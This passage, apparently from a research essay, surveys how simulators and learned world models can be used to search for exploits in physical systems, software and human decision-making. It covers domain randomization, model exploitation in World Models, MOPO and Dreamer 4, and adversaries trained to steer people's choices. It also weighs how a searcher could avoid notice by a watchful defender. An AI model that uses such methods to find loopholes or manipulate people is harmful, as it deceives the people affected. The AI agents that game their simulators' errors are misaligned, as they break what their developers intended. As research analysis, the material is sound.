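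Randomization also doesn't help with a mistake that every version of the simulator shares. In OpenAI's hide-and-seek game, changing the friction or the weight of the boxes would probably not have stopped box surfing, because the software let agents push themselves along in the air at any setting. Running the strategy in simulators written by different teams is a better test for such mistakes. Muratore and colleagues report notable differences when a controller trained in the Vortex physics engine ran in the Bullet engine, and vice versa. Such differences usually come from how the engines handle friction and contact, among other things.

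The theory has the same limitation. In *Provable Sim-to-real Transfer in Continuous Domain with Partial Observations*, Hu, Zhong and colleagues (2022) analyse a related method, which picks the policy with the smallest worst-case shortfall across a family of simulators. For a class of linear systems with random noise, they prove that the policy's shortfall in reality grows at most with the square root of the product of the task's length and a measure of the family's complexity, apart from logarithmic factors. Quadrupling either quantity therefore roughly doubles the bound. The proof assumes that one simulator in the family is exactly right. Hand-built simulators of physical systems rarely meet that condition, and they never do if they all omit a mechanism that is present in the real system.

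### What transfers now

In 2023, Swift, an autonomous racing drone trained by reinforcement learning in simulation, outperformed human champions. According to Aljalbout and colleagues, Swift's developers combined domain randomization with careful measurement of the real drone. Roboticists often make transfer to the real world easier by keeping a robot slow, since slow movements are less sensitive to errors in the simulator, but a racing drone has to fly fast. Near the limits of its performance, even the drop in battery voltage under load can matter, and simulators rarely include it.

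Swift is now three years old, and simulation has become a standard way to train robots. Aljalbout and colleagues list successes in four-legged movement over rough ground, two-legged walking, handling objects with robot fingers, and assembling parts. Most of the remaining problems involve contact and soft or flexible materials. Simulators commonly treat objects as perfectly rigid and assume they touch at only a few points, because a more accurate calculation would be too slow.

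Some of the other differences they list resemble the defences an exploit would have to get past. Engineers often give real robots safety mechanisms, such as virtual walls, but leave them out of the simulator, so a search may find a strategy that the real machine would block. Simulated people usually follow fixed patterns of movement, which a policy can also take advantage of.

World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) describes a more automated way to build the simulator. The company records a real task, including the robot, its sensors, the objects and some demonstrations, and reconstructs it as an interactive simulation, partly with learned models. It then generates thousands of variations with different clutter, lighting, physics and camera positions. Policies trained entirely in these simulations have transferred directly to several kinds of robot and operated for hours at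 a time. World Labs describes this as learning with no real-world training data, which is true of the policy, but the simulator is built from recordings of the task the robot will do. Those recordings are easy to make at a packing table the developer can access, but someone looking for a loophole in another organisation's equipment might have no way to get them.

### Measuring transfer

A developer who has tried several policies in both the simulator and reality can calculate how well one predicts the other. Kadian and colleagues introduced the sim-versus-real correlation coefficient, or SRCC, for this purpose in *Sim2Real Predictivity* (2019). If x is a policy's score in the simulator and y is its score in reality, then:

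SRCC = Σ(x − mean x)(y − mean y) / √(Σ(x − mean x)² × Σ(y − mean y)²)

An SRCC of 1 means that the real scores rise in a straight line with the simulated ones, and a value near 0 means that the simulated scores are little help in predicting the real ones. Suppose four policies succeed 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of the time in the simulator, and 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% of the time in reality. The SRCC is 1, although each policy does 40 percentage points worse in reality, and a developer can still use the simulator to choose the best policy.

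Kadian and colleagues scanned a real space, then compared how the same navigation software performed on a simulated robot and a real one. With the settings from a 2019 competition for simulated robots, the SRCC for success was only 0.18, so competition rankings were a poor guide to which robot would do better in a real building. They then adjusted the settings to raise the SRCC, until simulated performance predicted real performance well. A later paper, *Automatically Improving Simulation Physics for Articulated Objects* (2026), applies the same measure to simulated objects with moving parts, by comparing how often a standard test succeeds on each object in the simulator and on its real counterpart.

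A high SRCC is less reassuring for exploit search, because it averages over all the policies and the searcher cares mainly about the top one. For example, a test might include 90 policies, ten each with simulated success rates of 10%, 20% and so on up to 90%, that all do exactly as well in reality. Adding one policy that exploits a bug, and so always succeeds in the simulator and never in reality, would only lower the SRCC from 1 to 0.92. But a searcher who picks the policy with the highest simulated score would get the one that never works in reality.

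The simulation optimization bias, or SOB, is aimed more directly at this problem. It measures how much a search overestimates its winner because it chose that winner using a limited sample of simulated worlds:

SOB = average of the winner's score in n sampled worlds − best possible average score over all worlds

For example, suppose friction is equally likely to be low or high. Policy A earns 10 points when friction is low and 0 when it is high, and policy B does the opposite. Either policy earns 5 on average. A search that samples one world will pick the policy that does best in that world and report a score of 10, so the bias is 5. With two sampled worlds, half the time both have the same friction and the chosen policy scores 10, and half the time they differ and either policy scores 5. The average reported score is 7.5, so the bias is 2.5. With 100 worlds, the bias falls to about 0.4.

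*Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning* turns this into a rule for when to stop training. The algorithm trains a candidate policy in some random worlds, then trains several copies of it further in other random worlds. If the copies improve a lot, the candidate fits its original training worlds too closely. Training ends when a cautious estimate of the possible improvement is small enough. Muratore and colleagues report that policies trained this way transferred directly to real equipment in two experiments.

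The SRCC requires real trials, which the searcher may have wanted to avoid. The SOB does not, but it compares simulated worlds only with others from the same family, so it cannot detect a bug that they all share.

A cheaper check is to take a recording of the real system, repeat the same actions in the simulator, and measure how far the simulated path diverges from the recorded one. Aljalbout and colleagues recommend this when real tests of a policy are too dangerous or expensive. A large error is a clear warning, but a small one is reassuring only for actions like those in the recording.

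### Using a poor simulator to explore

A simulator that is too inaccurate to produce any strategy that works in reality can still reduce the number of real trials needed. *Overcoming the Sim-to-Real Gap* (Wagenmaker, Huang and colleagues, 2024) proposes using such a simulator to learn how to explore. Getting close enough to learn something useful often doesn't take the very precise actions that solving the task may require.

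They illustrate this with a system that works like a combination lock. At each step the agent chooses between two actions, and it reaches the decisive state only if it chooses the first action every time. With 20 steps, an agent that acts at random has roughly one chance in half a million of getting there. The simulator is correct at every step except the last, where it wrongly shows that the decisive state isn't worth reaching. The best policy in the simulator therefore always chooses the second action, and adding a few random actions to it almost never leads to the decisive state.

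This is a missed loophole, but the simulator correctly models the route to the decisive state. If the searcher trains a set of policies to reach as many different states as possible, one of them will reach that state in the simulator. The same policy will reach it in reality, where the searcher can see what happens at the last step.

Wagenmaker and colleagues prove that under certain conditions the number of real attempts grows only polynomially with the number of steps. With random exploration, or with the simulator's best policy plus random actions, it can grow exponentially. The conditions are these:

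- The simulator and the real system have the same states, actions, rewards and starting point, and differ only in what happens after an action.
- A limited number of features, d, is enough to describe how each system moves from state to state, and the searcher knows the simulator's features.
- Some policy can reach every part of the simulator's feature space reasonably often.
- The learning method can represent the value functions that it has to estimate in both systems.
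- The simulator's largest error in any transition probability is at most λ/(64dHA³), where H is the number of steps, A is the number of actions and λ measures how easily policies can reach the hardest part of the feature space.

The last condition is very strict. With 10 features, 10 steps and two actions, λ can be at most 0.1, so the simulator may misplace no more than about two millionths of the probability at any step. The simulation lemma implies that the best policy in a simulator that accurate would already come within 0.0004 points of the best real one, out of a possible 10. The bound on the number of attempts is just as impractical. It grows with the sixteenth power of the number of steps, so doubling the steps multiplies it by 65,536. The theorem is useful mainly as proof that a simulator can help even when its own best policy falls short. Wagenmaker and colleagues leave open whether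 the accuracy condition is necessary.

Their experiments suggest that the method works with much worse simulators. A robot arm had to push a puck from the centre of a table to its edge. The researchers trained 15 exploration policies for 20 million steps in a simulator, with varied friction and added noise. They also trained a policy to do the task itself, which worked in the simulator but failed on the real arm, even with domain randomization. Further training on the real arm failed in all six runs when this policy collected the data, but succeeded in all six when the exploration policies did. The exploration policies pushed the puck more often, which gave the learning algorithm more pushes to learn from.

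The proof also requires the agent to take random actions in the real system after following an exploration policy. Two systems can have very similar transition probabilities and still differ in which states an agent must visit to find the best policy. The exploration policy gets the agent near those states, and the random actions cover the remaining few steps.

Someone looking for exploits could use this method to find some of the loopholes that a hand-built simulator lacks, if the simulator models most of the route to them correctly. It would not have led from a simulator without radio waves to Bird and Layzell's radio, because the simulator and the real system would not have had the same states. It also brings back part of the difficulty of searching in the real world, because the searcher has to make many real attempts that are not expected to succeed, in unfamiliar parts of the target.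 That is acceptable with a puck on a table, but a watchful defender could notice the exploration long before the searcher finds anything.

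## When the simulator is learned from data

Writing a simulator by hand requires knowing the target's rules. A neural network can instead learn to predict the target's behavior from recordings, which helps when that behavior is hard to put into equations, as with folding cloth or the results of a web search. These learned world models are most reliable in situations that resemble their recordings, which seldom include the unusual actions that loopholes tend to involve.

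### The model-based loop

Model-based reinforcement learning is trial and error that makes most of its trials inside a learned model. Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019) set out the usual loop in *When to Trust Your Model*:

1. Collect real experience. The current policy acts in the real system, and the searcher records each state, action, reward and next state.
2. Fit a model. A network learns to predict the next state and the reward from the state and the action.
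3. Search. The learning algorithm improves the policy inside the model.
4. Test. The improved policy acts in the real system.
5. Add the new recordings to the old ones and fit the model again.

A strategy that works only in the model fails at the fourth step, and the recording of that failure gives the network training data on what really happens there. Each real trial therefore both tests a strategy and improves the simulator. The earlier cost formula would count such a trial twice, because it counts real trials and building the simulator separately.

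The loop can save a lot of real experience. With a model, an algorithm controlling a simulated four-legged robot learned as much from 300,000 steps as it did from 3 million steps without one. A one-legged robot needed the equivalent of 14 minutes of experience and a two-legged one 40 minutes. The "real" system in these tests was a physics engine, as it is in much of this research, so these savings were not measured on physical robots.

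Some searchers can't keep testing in the real world and refitting the model. A hospital won't let a half-trained policy choose drug doses, for example, and a watchful defender won't allow a second attempt. In offline reinforcement learning, which covers these cases, the searcher fits the model once to a fixed set of recordings and tests nothing until the search is over. Errors in the model therefore go uncorrected during the search, which has plenty of time to find them.

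### What a world model predicts

In *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, Zhu (2026) distinguishes models that learn what usually happens next from models that learn how the world responds to an action. Only the second kind is much use in a search for exploits. A model trained on video of people shopping online may have learned that customers who enter a voucher usually go on to pay, but still be unable to predict what happens if they enter it again.

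Models that do respond to actions differ in what they predict:

- A video model predicts the next images from a camera or a screen.
- A latent model compresses each observation into a short list of numbers and predicts the next list. This makes it fast, but a detail that the compression drops is gone for the search as well.
- A language model predicts the text that a system would send back, such as the output of a command or a page of search results.

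These categories overlap, because many video models also work on compressed images and turn them back into pictures at the end. A language model can simulate software surprisingly well. In one example from *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a report by Alibaba's Qwen team, the model correctly predicts that a program will run out of memory and writes the error message, without running the program. But if the model fails to detect a flaw in a program, the simulated version won't have it. Anyone who can get the program would do better to run an exact copy.

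### Cheating in a learned dream

The best-known demonstration of model exploitation, in which a search finds strategies that rely on a simulator's errors and fail in reality, is in *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018). It used a scenario from the video game Doom in which monsters on the far side of a room throw fireballs at the player. The player scores one point for every time step it stays alive, up to 2,100 steps, or about a minute. An average score of 750 counts as solving the task.

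Ha and Schmidhuber first recorded 10,000 games in which the player moved at random. One network learned to compress each picture into 64 numbers. A second learned to predict the next 64 numbers and whether the player would die. Together the two networks made a playable imitation of the game, which the researchers called a dream. An evolutionary algorithm then trained a very small controller, with 1,088 adjustable numbers, entirely inside the dream. Random players survive about 210 steps on average, so building the simulator would have taken only about 17 hours of recorded play, plus computing.

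In early experiments, the controller found a way of moving that stopped the monsters from shooting in some games. If a fireball began to form anyway, the controller could make it vanish by moving in a certain way. Neither trick exists in the real game. The network had learned only roughly how fireballs behave, and it couldn't keep track of how many monsters were in the room. The controller could also read the network's internal memory, which Ha and Schmidhuber compare to letting a player see everything stored in the game's engine.

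They used randomness to address this. The second network predicts a spread of possible futures, and a setting called the temperature controls how freely the dream samples from them. They trained a controller at each of five temperatures, then tested each controller in 100 real games.

| Temperature | Average steps survived in the dream | Average steps survived in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
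| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

At the lowest temperature, the dream nearly always followed the most likely future, in which no monster shoots. Every policy scored well there, so the search had no basis for choosing between them, and the policy it selected did slightly worse in the real game than random movement. At a temperature of 1.15, the fireballs were so erratic that no trick for putting them out could work reliably, and the controller had to learn to dodge. At 1.30, the dream was too hard for the controller to learn much.

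The correlation between the two columns is −0.91. A developer who chose the controller with the highest score in its own dream would have picked the worst of the five in the real game. The right temperature could be identified only from the last column, which took 500 real games to fill in. As with the noise that Jakobi and colleagues added to their robot simulator, the right amount of randomness helps, but finding it takes real trials.

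Dharna and colleagues include the case in their collection of surprising AI behaviour and describe the agent as optimizing against the quirks of a neural network. Exploiting a learned model is closely related to specification gaming. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that for any two policies that a model ranks the wrong way round, some faulty reward function would reverse their ranking in the real system. A search exploits an error in the model, such as a monster that can't shoot, in the same way that it exploits a badly written scoring rule.

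### Short rollouts

A rollout is a run of the policy inside the model. Ha and Schmidhuber's rollouts lasted a whole game, so small errors in the model could add up. Model-based policy optimization (MBPO), a method by Janner and colleagues, starts each rollout from a state the policy has visited in the real environment and continues for only a few steps. The policy can still learn strategies much longer than a rollout, because the learning algorithm estimates the value of the state where each rollout stops.

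The mathematics at first argued against using a model at all. Janner and colleagues derived a guarantee on how much worse a policy could do in reality than in these short rollouts, and the guarantee was strongest with rollouts of zero steps. It assumed the worst about how quickly the model's errors grow as the policy moves away from the one that collected the data. They then measured this growth and found that it was slower, especially for models trained on more data. Their revised guarantee implies a simple rule. After k steps, one more simulated step is worth taking as long as

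γ^k × (change in policy) > (model error under the new policy)

Here γ is the discount factor, the change in policy is the highest probability in any state that the new policy chooses differently from the old one, and the model error is the share of probability that the model puts on the wrong next state. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a policy change of 10%, the best rollout length is 16 steps if the model error is 2% and seven steps if it is 5%. If the error is 10% or more, the searcher should not use the model.

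In experiments with the one-legged robot, the best schedule lengthened the rollouts from one step to 15 as training went on, but one-step rollouts gave much of the same benefit. Rollouts of 200 steps did worse, and those of 500 steps were too inaccurate to learn from. Janner and colleagues also checked for model exploitation by comparing a trained policy's score in the model with its score in the real environment. The two were closely correlated, and across all their tasks the models tended to underestimate the real score, whereas exploitation would make them overestimate it. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, developers who trust their model often train on 5 to 20 simulated steps for each real one. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) describes a later method that estimates where the model is reliable and adapts the rollouts accordingly.

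Short rollouts can only find loopholes close to recorded states. In the online shop imagined earlier, many customers have entered a voucher once, so a one-step rollout from that recorded state can try entering it again. Short rollouts can't at first reach a loophole that begins ten unusual steps away from anything a customer has done. Repeating the loop can bring the search closer to it, because every real test adds new starting points, but an offline search has only the starting points in its recordings.

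### Several models instead of one

MBPO also trains several networks, each on a different random sample of the same data, and picks one at random for each simulated step. A trick that relies on one network's mistake stops working as soon as another network is picked. If only one network in five makes the mistake and the trick needs it ten times in a row, the chance of picking that network every time is about one in 10 million.

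These networks, called an ensemble, also give a rough measure of the model's uncertainty. Their predictions mostly agree where there is plenty of data and tend to differ where there is little. But networks trained on the same recordings can share a mistake. If nobody in the recordings ever asked for a second refund, all five may predict that a second request will succeed because the first one always did, and the searcher would treat their agreement as evidence that the prediction is correct.

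### Pessimism where the data is thin

For offline searches, Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, add a penalty for uncertainty:

penalized reward = predicted reward − λ × u

The quantity u estimates how wrong the model may be about a given action in a given state, and λ sets how heavily the search penalises that estimated error. If u is never smaller than the model's true error and λ is large enough, a policy's total penalised reward can't exceed what the policy would earn in reality, so the search maximises a lower bound on real reward. In practice nobody has an estimate with that property. Yu and colleagues use the largest standard deviation that any network in the ensemble gives for its prediction, which can be smaller than the true error, and leave the user to choose λ.

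The invented shop example shows how much depends on that choice. The searcher has a learned model of the shop and three strategies to compare. The first is an ordinary discount that many customers have used. The second is the voucher that works twice, which is a real loophole. The third is the double refund, which exists only in the model.

| Strategy | Predicted profit | Uncertainty (u) | Score at λ = 1 | Score at λ = 1.35 | Score at λ = 2 | Real profit |
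|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discount | $1 | $0.10 | $0.90 | $0.87 | $0.80 | $1 |
| Voucher used twice | $5 | $3 | $2.00 | $0.95 | −$1.00 | $5 |
| Double refund | $40 | $30 | $10.00 | −$0.50 | −$20.00 | $0 |

A weak penalty leads the search to the double refund, which earns nothing, and a strong one leads it to the discount. The search finds the voucher only if λ is between about 1.30 and 1.38, and the searcher can't identify this range without trying the strategies in the real shop. The full method also subtracts a penalty at every step, so a loophole that needs several unfamiliar steps in a row is penalized several times.

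MOReL, a method from the same year, replaces the gradual penalty with a cut-off. According to Yu and colleagues, it ends a rollout wherever uncertainty passes a threshold, much as Kearns and Singh's algorithm sent every unknown transition to a dead end. A single uncertain step is therefore enough to eliminate a strategy, whereas a gradual penalty lets a policy take one or two risky actions and then return to states where uncertainty is low.

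Yu and colleagues tested the penalty on 12 sets of recordings of simulated robots. MBPO scored higher with the penalty than without it on 11 of them. On the scale they used, a random policy scores about 0 and an expert about 100. On one set, for a robot shaped like a running animal, the penalty raised the score from 9.7 to 63.3.

Half of the twelfth set came from a fully trained one-legged robot, so the recordings contained expert behaviour. Copying the recordings scored 111.9, while MBPO scored 56.0 and the penalized search scored 23.7. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) reports that MOPO often fails to recover expert-level performance even when the data includes it. If pessimism can lose a good strategy despite having recordings of it, it seems unwise to count on pessimism to keep a good strategy that was never recorded.

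### Whether pessimism removes real loopholes

The searcher wants the uncertainty penalty to remove spurious loopholes, but real loopholes also tend to lie where the data is thin, so the penalty can remove them too. Yu and colleagues' main theorem guarantees that the policy the search returns will earn at least as much as any other policy, minus 2λ times the other policy's total discounted uncertainty. With rewards of up to 1 per step and a discount factor of 0.9, the most a policy can earn is 10, and the theory sets λ at 9. A strategy with an uncertainty of 1% at every step could then be up to 1.8 points better than the one the search returns. Once the uncertainty reaches about 5.6% per step, the theorem no longer guarantees anything, and the search may miss a perfect strategy.

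The conflict is only partial, because a model's uncertainty can be low even in unfamiliar situations. Yu and colleagues took recordings of the animal robot running and searched for a policy that made it jump as high as possible while running. The best recorded run would have scored 1,809 on the new task, while the search reached 4,017 with the penalty and 2,971 without it. In a second test, a four-legged robot that had only run straight ahead in the recordings had to run at an angle of 30 degrees. The best recording scored 2,312, the penalized search 2,531, and the unpenalized search only 14. So a penalized search can go well beyond its recordings where the model generalizes correctly and its networks make similar predictions.

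A real loophole can survive the penalty in the same way if it follows from regularities the model learned elsewhere. Jumping is a new combination of physics that was mostly in the training data already. The voucher is a harder case because it depends on an omission in the shop's code, which a network could not infer from the behaviour of other vouchers.

In the earlier cost model, finding an exploit took 201 real trials and cost $22,100 plus the simulator. Suppose a penalty rejects 99% of the useless strategies that would have passed, but also 90% of the working ones. The searcher then needs only 21 real trials, but has to run 20 million simulated trials instead of 2 million, so the total is again $22,100. The penalty therefore benefits only searchers who fear detection, because they run fewer real trials for the same money. If the target has only one loophole and the penalty hides it, no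 searcher who uses the penalty will find it.

### Testing the uncertain candidates

A searcher who can run some real trials can instead seek out places where the model is uncertain. Yu and colleagues point out that when a policy can keep interacting with the real system, the model's errors in unfamiliar places often drive useful exploration, because the policy goes there and the new data corrects the model. They consider these errors harmful only when no more data is coming. Ha and Schmidhuber suggest rewarding the policy in the real system for reaching places that the model predicts badly, which in effect reverses the sign of the penalty.

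In the shop, one real attempt at each trick would show that the voucher works and the refund fails, and both results would go into the data. Whether an attempt is worthwhile depends on what it costs and how often the searcher could repeat the trick. If a failed attempt costs $2 and a working voucher could earn $5 a hundred times, the voucher is worth trying at any chance of success above 0.4%. A pessimistic search would reject it even at chances well above that. But the case for pessimism is strong when a strategy might set off an alarm, wreck a machine or hurt someone.

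RENEW tries to correct a learned model's errors without any real trials, by asking which of two imagined sequences looks more realistic. Asking which sequence does better at the task could reinforce an error, since someone might prefer a sequence that passes through a wall because it arrives sooner. Bhamidipaty and colleagues report that, on a small sliding puzzle, concentrating the questions where the model was uncertain left roughly half as much error as spreading them evenly. On Sokoban, a game about pushing boxes, evenly spread questions made the model worse than before, apparently because they overwrote things it already had right.

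Comparisons are easy to collect, but each one carries little information. A model trained from scratch needed about a million of them to become as accurate as one trained on 1,000 recorded transitions. A program, not people, made the comparisons by measuring which imagined result was closer to the true one, so the experiments don't show how many real loopholes human judges would delete. It may be sensible to use people's judgement for objects that pass through walls, and real tests for anything that merely looks too profitable.

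### Minecraft from recordings

These ideas now work on a much larger scale. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, trained an agent called Dreamer 4 to find diamonds in Minecraft, a game in which players dig up materials and make tools in an endless generated landscape. An experienced player takes about 20 minutes, or 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions. Dreamer 4 never touched the game during training. It had only 2,541 hours of recordings of hired players, and its training went as follows:

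1. A video model learned to predict the next frames from earlier frames and the player's actions.
2. The same network learned to imitate the players on 20 tasks, from cutting wood to mining diamonds, and to predict when a task had succeeded.
3. Reinforcement learning improved the policy inside the video model, in rollouts that started from recorded moments.

In 1,000 hour-long Minecraft games in new worlds, Dreamer 4 made a stone pickaxe in more than 90% of games and an iron one in 29%. It found diamonds in seven games (0.7%). The strongest imitation agent built on a general vision-language model made an iron pickaxe in 11% of games. Practice inside the learned world model helped Dreamer 4 most with the later, harder items, and also made it faster.

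Dreamer 4's model is far more accurate than earlier ones. Hafner and colleagues had a person play inside it and attempt 16 tasks, such as building a wall or riding in a boat. The player completed 14, compared with five in the best earlier model tested, which tended to add large structures that the player had never built. Dreamer 4's model still keeps track of only the last 9.6 seconds, and items in the player's inventory sometimes change for no reason. These inventory changes would be the first problem in a search for exploits.

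Several design choices keep the search away from such errors. Rollouts start from real moments, as in MBPO. A penalty keeps the policy close to the human players' behaviour, which Hafner and colleagues say confines it to reasonable actions. They also trained the video model on a plain sample of the recordings, without the extra clips of successful play, because a model trained mostly on successes would predict success too often.

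*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) describes earlier agents in the same series that learned to find diamonds from scratch, with no human data, by playing the actual game for 100 million steps. At the game's 20 steps a second, that is about 58 days of continuous play. Dreamer 4 learned from at least as much experience, since its recordings contain about 183 million frames, but that experience came from people who already knew the game. They played it safely and only had to do so once, and no partly trained agent had to make mistakes in it.

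Much of the data could also be video without recorded actions. The model predicted the effects of actions nearly as well when only 100 of the 2,541 hours included the players' actions as when all of them did, reaching 85% on one measure of image accuracy and 100% on another. When the training data included actions only from the game's ordinary landscape, the model still predicted their effects fairly well in two strange regions for which it had only video. This affects the cost of a simulator, because video of a target is usually much easier to get than a log of what someone did to it.

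### Simulated search engines and real robots

*Qwen-AgentWorld* trained language models on more than 10 million recorded interactions to imitate seven kinds of system, including command lines, web browsers, phones and search engines. The Qwen team then used the resulting simulator to train agents. In one experiment, an agent practised searching for information in invented worlds, where the simulator made up every page and every fact, so the agent couldn't answer from memory.

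The team tested the agent on a real search benchmark that rewards complete and correct tables of information. Surprisingly, training with the simulator improved its score more than training with a live search engine. The untrained agent scored 34.0%. It scored 45.6% after 60 rounds of training with the search engine and 50.3% after 60 rounds with the simulator.

The agent trained in the simulator did better because the team had instructed the simulator to leave full answers out of the search results, so the agent learned to open the pages and read them. It went from 2.5 page readings per task to 4, while the agent trained on the live engine dropped to 1.5. The simulator's accuracy had little to do with the result. In another experiment, with agents that use software tools, simulated training without such instructions had little effect. The score on one benchmark fell from 32.4% to 31.5%,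 and on another it rose from 21.5% to 24.6%. With instructions, the scores reached 36.1% and 33.8%.

All the tested models also simulated search worse than any other domain. The best accuracy score was 37.8 for search, against 68.5 for software engineering. An agent can learn good research habits from a search engine whose results are all false, because the habits don't depend on any one result. But an exploit usually depends on a particular detail, so this kind of success is weak evidence that an exploit would transfer.

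The Qwen team says that tests in real environments rule out the possibility that its agents exploited quirks of the simulator. The tests do show that the average gain was real, but they can't show that the agents learned no tricks that work only in the simulator, since those would just have lowered the gain. The team also says that it wants to reach conditions that real systems rarely produce, and systems that outsiders can't run, such as a company's private software, rather than to cut costs. But the simulator is less useful without a detailed description of the system's starting state, which someone attacking a private system would often lack.

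Learned simulators have also been used to train policies for physical robots. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) adapts the MOPO penalty to policies for real robots, using a model that learns only from existing recordings. In *Hybrid Particle-Voxel Dynamics for Multimodal 3D World Simulation*, Wang, Chou and colleagues trained policies purely on data from a learned three-dimensional model, then filmed a two-armed robot using them to fold cloth, insert a plug and push a block into place. Their project page gives no success rates, so the films show that transfer is possible but not how often it works. The page also has a public demonstration, with a warning that the cloth will look strange if the user moves the arms to positions not covered by the training data.

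### New loopholes or ordinary skill

In none of these results did a search find a new loophole in a learned model that then worked in the real system. Dreamer 4 learned to do what its human players had done, somewhat better than by imitation alone, and a penalty discouraged it from doing anything else. Qwen's agents learned to read more carefully, and the robots folded cloth. The running robot that learned to jump came closest to a discovery, because nobody had recorded that behaviour, but jumping was physically possible all along and was a skill the searchers had asked for.

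The success of learned simulators at teaching skills isn't evidence that they can reveal exploits. There are usually many good ways to perform a skill, and a policy can learn one of them from a model that is wrong about a great deal, but a loophole may work in only one way. These experiments don't rule out learned models revealing loopholes, because nobody was looking for any.

Learned models may also miss loopholes more often than they contain them, because a network fills the gaps in its data with whatever usually happens. If nearly every shop in its data refuses a voucher the second time, it will probably predict a refusal even from a shop that would accept the voucher again. Bhamidipaty and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Kang and others, which found that large video models generalise from similar cases rather than extracting general physical rules. A model that had extracted the rules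 could in principle reveal consequences that nobody had seen, but one that relies on similar cases is less likely to.

OpenAI's hide-and-seek game would make a good test. Researchers could train a world model only on games played before any seeker had ridden a box, let new seekers practise inside it, and see whether they start to ride boxes. If they did, and the same policy worked in the original game, they would have found a real loophole by practising in a learned simulator. The result would probably depend on whether the early recordings included an agent standing on a box and trying to move. It would also be worth counting the other tricks that worked only in the model.

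### Road miles

Narayanan and Kapoor use self-driving cars as their example of the cost barrier. The slow rounds of driving they describe are in effect the model-based loop with a very expensive fourth step. A learned simulator would weaken their argument if it let developers skip many of those rounds.

Learning from recorded data can help with ordinary driving. Yu and colleagues give the example of a policy that learns from recordings of a safe driver, so it doesn't have to crash to learn. Rare events are harder. If a type of accident happens once in 100 million miles, a company with 10 million recorded miles has a 90% chance of never having seen it. Its model must then extrapolate to a case where a mistake could kill someone. Bhamidipaty and colleagues list near-failures on the road among the data that developers can't easily get more of.

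They also mention a robotaxi that kept driving with a pedestrian trapped underneath it because its software had no model of a person in that position. A simulator with the same gap would not have revealed the problem, however many miles the car drove in it. So a developer's total simulated miles isn't a good measure of how many road miles the simulator has replaced. A better measure would compare how many road miles a new version of the software needs before release with and without the simulator. None of the work described here makes that comparison.

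An attacker needs to find only one situation that a driving system handles badly. But the attacker, like the developer, needs a simulator that predicts how other drivers and pedestrians will react to a manoeuvre they have never seen. Recordings of normal traffic contain little evidence about those reactions.

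## When the target is people or institutions

Other people's reactions matter even more when the target is a person or an institution. Schneier expected hacks of human systems to come late, partly because nobody can copy a shopper or a tax office, or write down their rules the way an engineer writes down the laws of friction. A searcher can still record people's choices, fit a model to the recordings and search the model. One research team has done this and then tested the results on new people.

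### Adversaries trained on simulated players

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, built software opponents, which they called adversaries, to steer people's choices in simple games. They judged it unfeasible to train the adversaries on people directly, because people respond slowly and the training needs a great many games. They did this instead:

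1. They collected recordings of people playing an ordinary version of the game.
2. They trained a small neural network with a running memory to predict each player's next choice.
3. They froze this network and used reinforcement learning to train an adversary against it.
4. They ran the adversary on new players, whom they recruited online.

Using simulated players saved a lot of money. For one of the games, the researchers compared 18 versions of the adversary at nine stages of training, with 2,000 simulated games for each version at each stage, or 324,000 games in total, not counting training. At the basic payment of $0.40 per player, the same number of real games would have cost about $130,000. The final test used 157 people.

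In that game, a player chooses between two squares 100 times and earns a cent whenever the chosen square carries a reward. Before each choice, the adversary decides which squares will carry one, and it tries to make the player prefer one square, the target. It must place exactly 25 rewards on each square. The adversary learned to reward the target several times in a row, wait until the player had settled on it, and then use up the other square's rewards on turns when the player was unlikely to choose that square. This followed the rule, but the player saw far more rewards from the target than from the other square.

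In the 350-turn go/no-go game, the player presses a key when a common symbol appears and must hold back when a rare one does, which happens on 10% of turns. The adversary controlled only the timing of the rare symbols and couldn't see the player's responses. It put more rare symbols towards the end, when people in the recordings had made more mistakes.

In the trust game, the player receives 20 units in each of ten rounds and can send some of them to a partner. The experimenters triple the amount sent, and the partner decides how much to return. An adversary played the partner. One version aimed to earn as much as possible, and another aimed to leave both sides with equal totals. The selfish version returned a lot at first, which led players to send more. It then cut its repayments and returned nothing in the last round.

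| Game | People used to fit the model | New people tested | Result with new people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two squares | 484 | 157 | Chose the target 70% of the time |
| Go/no-go | 770 | 139 | Made 11.7 mistakes on average, against 9.5 with a random order |
| Trust, selfish adversary | 232 | 209 | Adversary earned more than a partner who repaid at random |
| Trust, fair adversary | 232 | 155 | Smaller gap in earnings than with random repayments |

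All four differences were statistically significant. With the two squares, the adversary got the model to choose the target 76.4% of the time. Measured from an even split, about three-quarters of that effect carried over to people. In the trust game, the adversaries also did slightly worse against people than against the model. The go/no-go effect was small, at about two extra mistakes in 350 turns.

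Dezfouli and colleagues also trained an adversary against Q-learning, a standard learning algorithm that could serve as a rough model of a person. The adversary steered Q-learning to the target 73.4% of the time, but steered the network fitted to people there only 58.1% of the time. Training against a plausible but wrong model of the player would therefore have lost most of the effect.

These games are much simpler than ordinary life. The model had to predict a choice among at most five moves, the players earned a cent at a time, and the adversary controlled everything in the game except the player's moves. The recordings also came from the same games as the final tests. In the trust game recordings, the partner repaid at random, so the model had data on every size of repayment. Someone trying to manipulate shoppers or voters would rarely have recordings like that. Dezfouli and colleagues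 warn that their model, like other learned models, may predict poorly in situations missing from its recordings. They kept their networks small to limit this, and suggest refitting the model after each test on people.

### What the adversaries changed

In *Attractor Inversion* (2026), George, Iyer and colleagues analysed adversaries of this kind in a two-choice game and a go/no-go game. They fitted a network with only four hidden units, small enough for a person to study how it works. For each kind of event, such as choosing a square and getting nothing, they calculated the preference the network would settle into if the event kept happening.

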